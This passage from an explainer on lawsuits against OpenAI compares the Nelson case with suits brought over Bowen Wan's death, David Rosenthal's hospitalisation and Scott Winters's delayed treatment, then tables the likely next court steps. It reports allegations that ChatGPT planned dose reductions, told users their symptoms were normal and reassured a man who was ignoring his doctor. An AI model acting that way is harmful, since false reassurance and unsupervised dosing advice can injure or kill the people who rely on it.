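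Adam was a minor, so a jury may expect more protection for him than for Nelson. But the Raines have to prove causation in a suicide, a difficulty Nelson's parents don't face.

### How does the Bowen Wan case compare?

The lawsuit over Bowen Wan's death is probably the closest to Nelson's. Wan, the Seattle woman with epilepsy, died in early 2026. Hindustan Times' *Woman dies after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce epilepsy medication* (2026) gives her age as 31. Her parents sued in a California state court on 27 October. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by designing her schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. No ruling has been reported, and it is unclear whether the case has joined the coordinated proceeding.

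Wan and Nelson both asked ChatGPT about amounts of a drug, and neither is reported to have been trying to die. The Straits Times reports that the chatbot also reassured Wan about warning signs. Similarly, on 17 May 2025, ChatGPT told Nelson that what he was feeling was normal for the drugs he had taken.

Wan's parents may find it easier to argue that ChatGPT was acting like a doctor. Doctors routinely plan how patients come off prescription drugs, but few would advise someone on recreational drug use. A jury might also blame Wan less than Nelson, because she was changing a treatment for an illness and he was mixing drugs with alcohol.

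Causation could be harder for Wan's parents to prove in one respect, because she died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also happen to people who take their medicine as prescribed. Seizures increase the risk, so her parents will probably need medical experts to show that she would have lived on her usual dose. In Nelson's case, the substances caused his death, and the dispute is about whether ChatGPT's reply led him to take the last one.

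Wan also died after AB 316 took effect in January 2026, so her parents have a better argument that the law applies to their case.

The fixed refusals that Nelson's parents want for questions about illicit drugs would not have protected Wan, who was asking about her own prescription. A rule against giving anyone a plan to change a prescription might have protected her, but it would also stop ChatGPT from explaining a plan that a doctor had already approved.

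### What about the other suits over medical advice?

David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, is suing OpenAI over what he calls unlicensed medical advice. He says ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him how much to take and reassured him when he ignored his doctor's advice. He went into hospital with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it in 2025, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (16 October 2026). Nobody has reported a ruling in his case.

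Like Nelson's parents, Rosenthal relies on California law and objects to advice about doses. But he survived, so he can testify about why he trusted ChatGPT and what he would have done if it had refused. Nelson's parents have to prove the same things about their son from his messages and from people who knew him. Rosenthal's testimony may not be decisive, however, because OpenAI can cross-examine him about why he ignored a doctor.

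Tech Justice Law also brought a case for Scott Winters, a pastor, in California state court in 2026. No ruling has been reported in that case either. Winters alleges that ChatGPT often mixed its medical advice with spiritual guidance, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He also blames ChatGPT for delaying his treatment, so his case is most relevant to the claim that ChatGPT should have told Nelson to get help.

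Each of these plaintiffs can win without the others. But if the cases stay with different judges, one judge could decide that the medical licensing law applies to a chatbot while another decides that it doesn't. An appeals court might then have to settle the question for all of them.

### What are the next steps?

No date is publicly known for a hearing in the Nelson case or for Schulman's next ruling. These are the main steps that could follow, though the order may vary and some may not happen.

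| Step | What it could decide | If it goes against the family |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request to add the case to the coordinated proceeding | Whether Schulman takes charge of it | They would continue before another judge, with less shared evidence. |
| Demurrer | Which of the nine claims can continue, and possibly whether ChatGPT can be treated as a product | They could often revise a rejected claim, and negligence might survive without product liability. |
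| Dispute over evidence | Whether OpenAI must hand over its tests, internal messages and full chat records | They would have to rely more on their own copy of the chats. |
| Choice of test cases | Which families go to trial first | They could wait years for their own trial. |
| Summary judgment, a ruling before trial on whether there is enough evidence | Whether a jury should hear the case | The affected claims would end unless they won an appeal. |
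| Trial | Whether OpenAI or Altman is liable, how much fault was Nelson's, and what damages to award | They would receive nothing unless they won an appeal. |

A judge would normally decide separately whether to order the changes to ChatGPT that the family wants, such as fixed refusals.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced their own lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states filed separately but share lawyers and much of the same wording. These cases won't decide whether Nelson's parents receive compensation, but they could reveal internal records that help the family, or lead OpenAI to change ChatGPT before the family's trial.

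The family and OpenAI could also settle at any point. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Megan Garcia's lawsuit and several others before any reached a jury. A settlement would spare Nelson's parents years of uncertainty, but OpenAI would probably not have to admit fault or publish its records.
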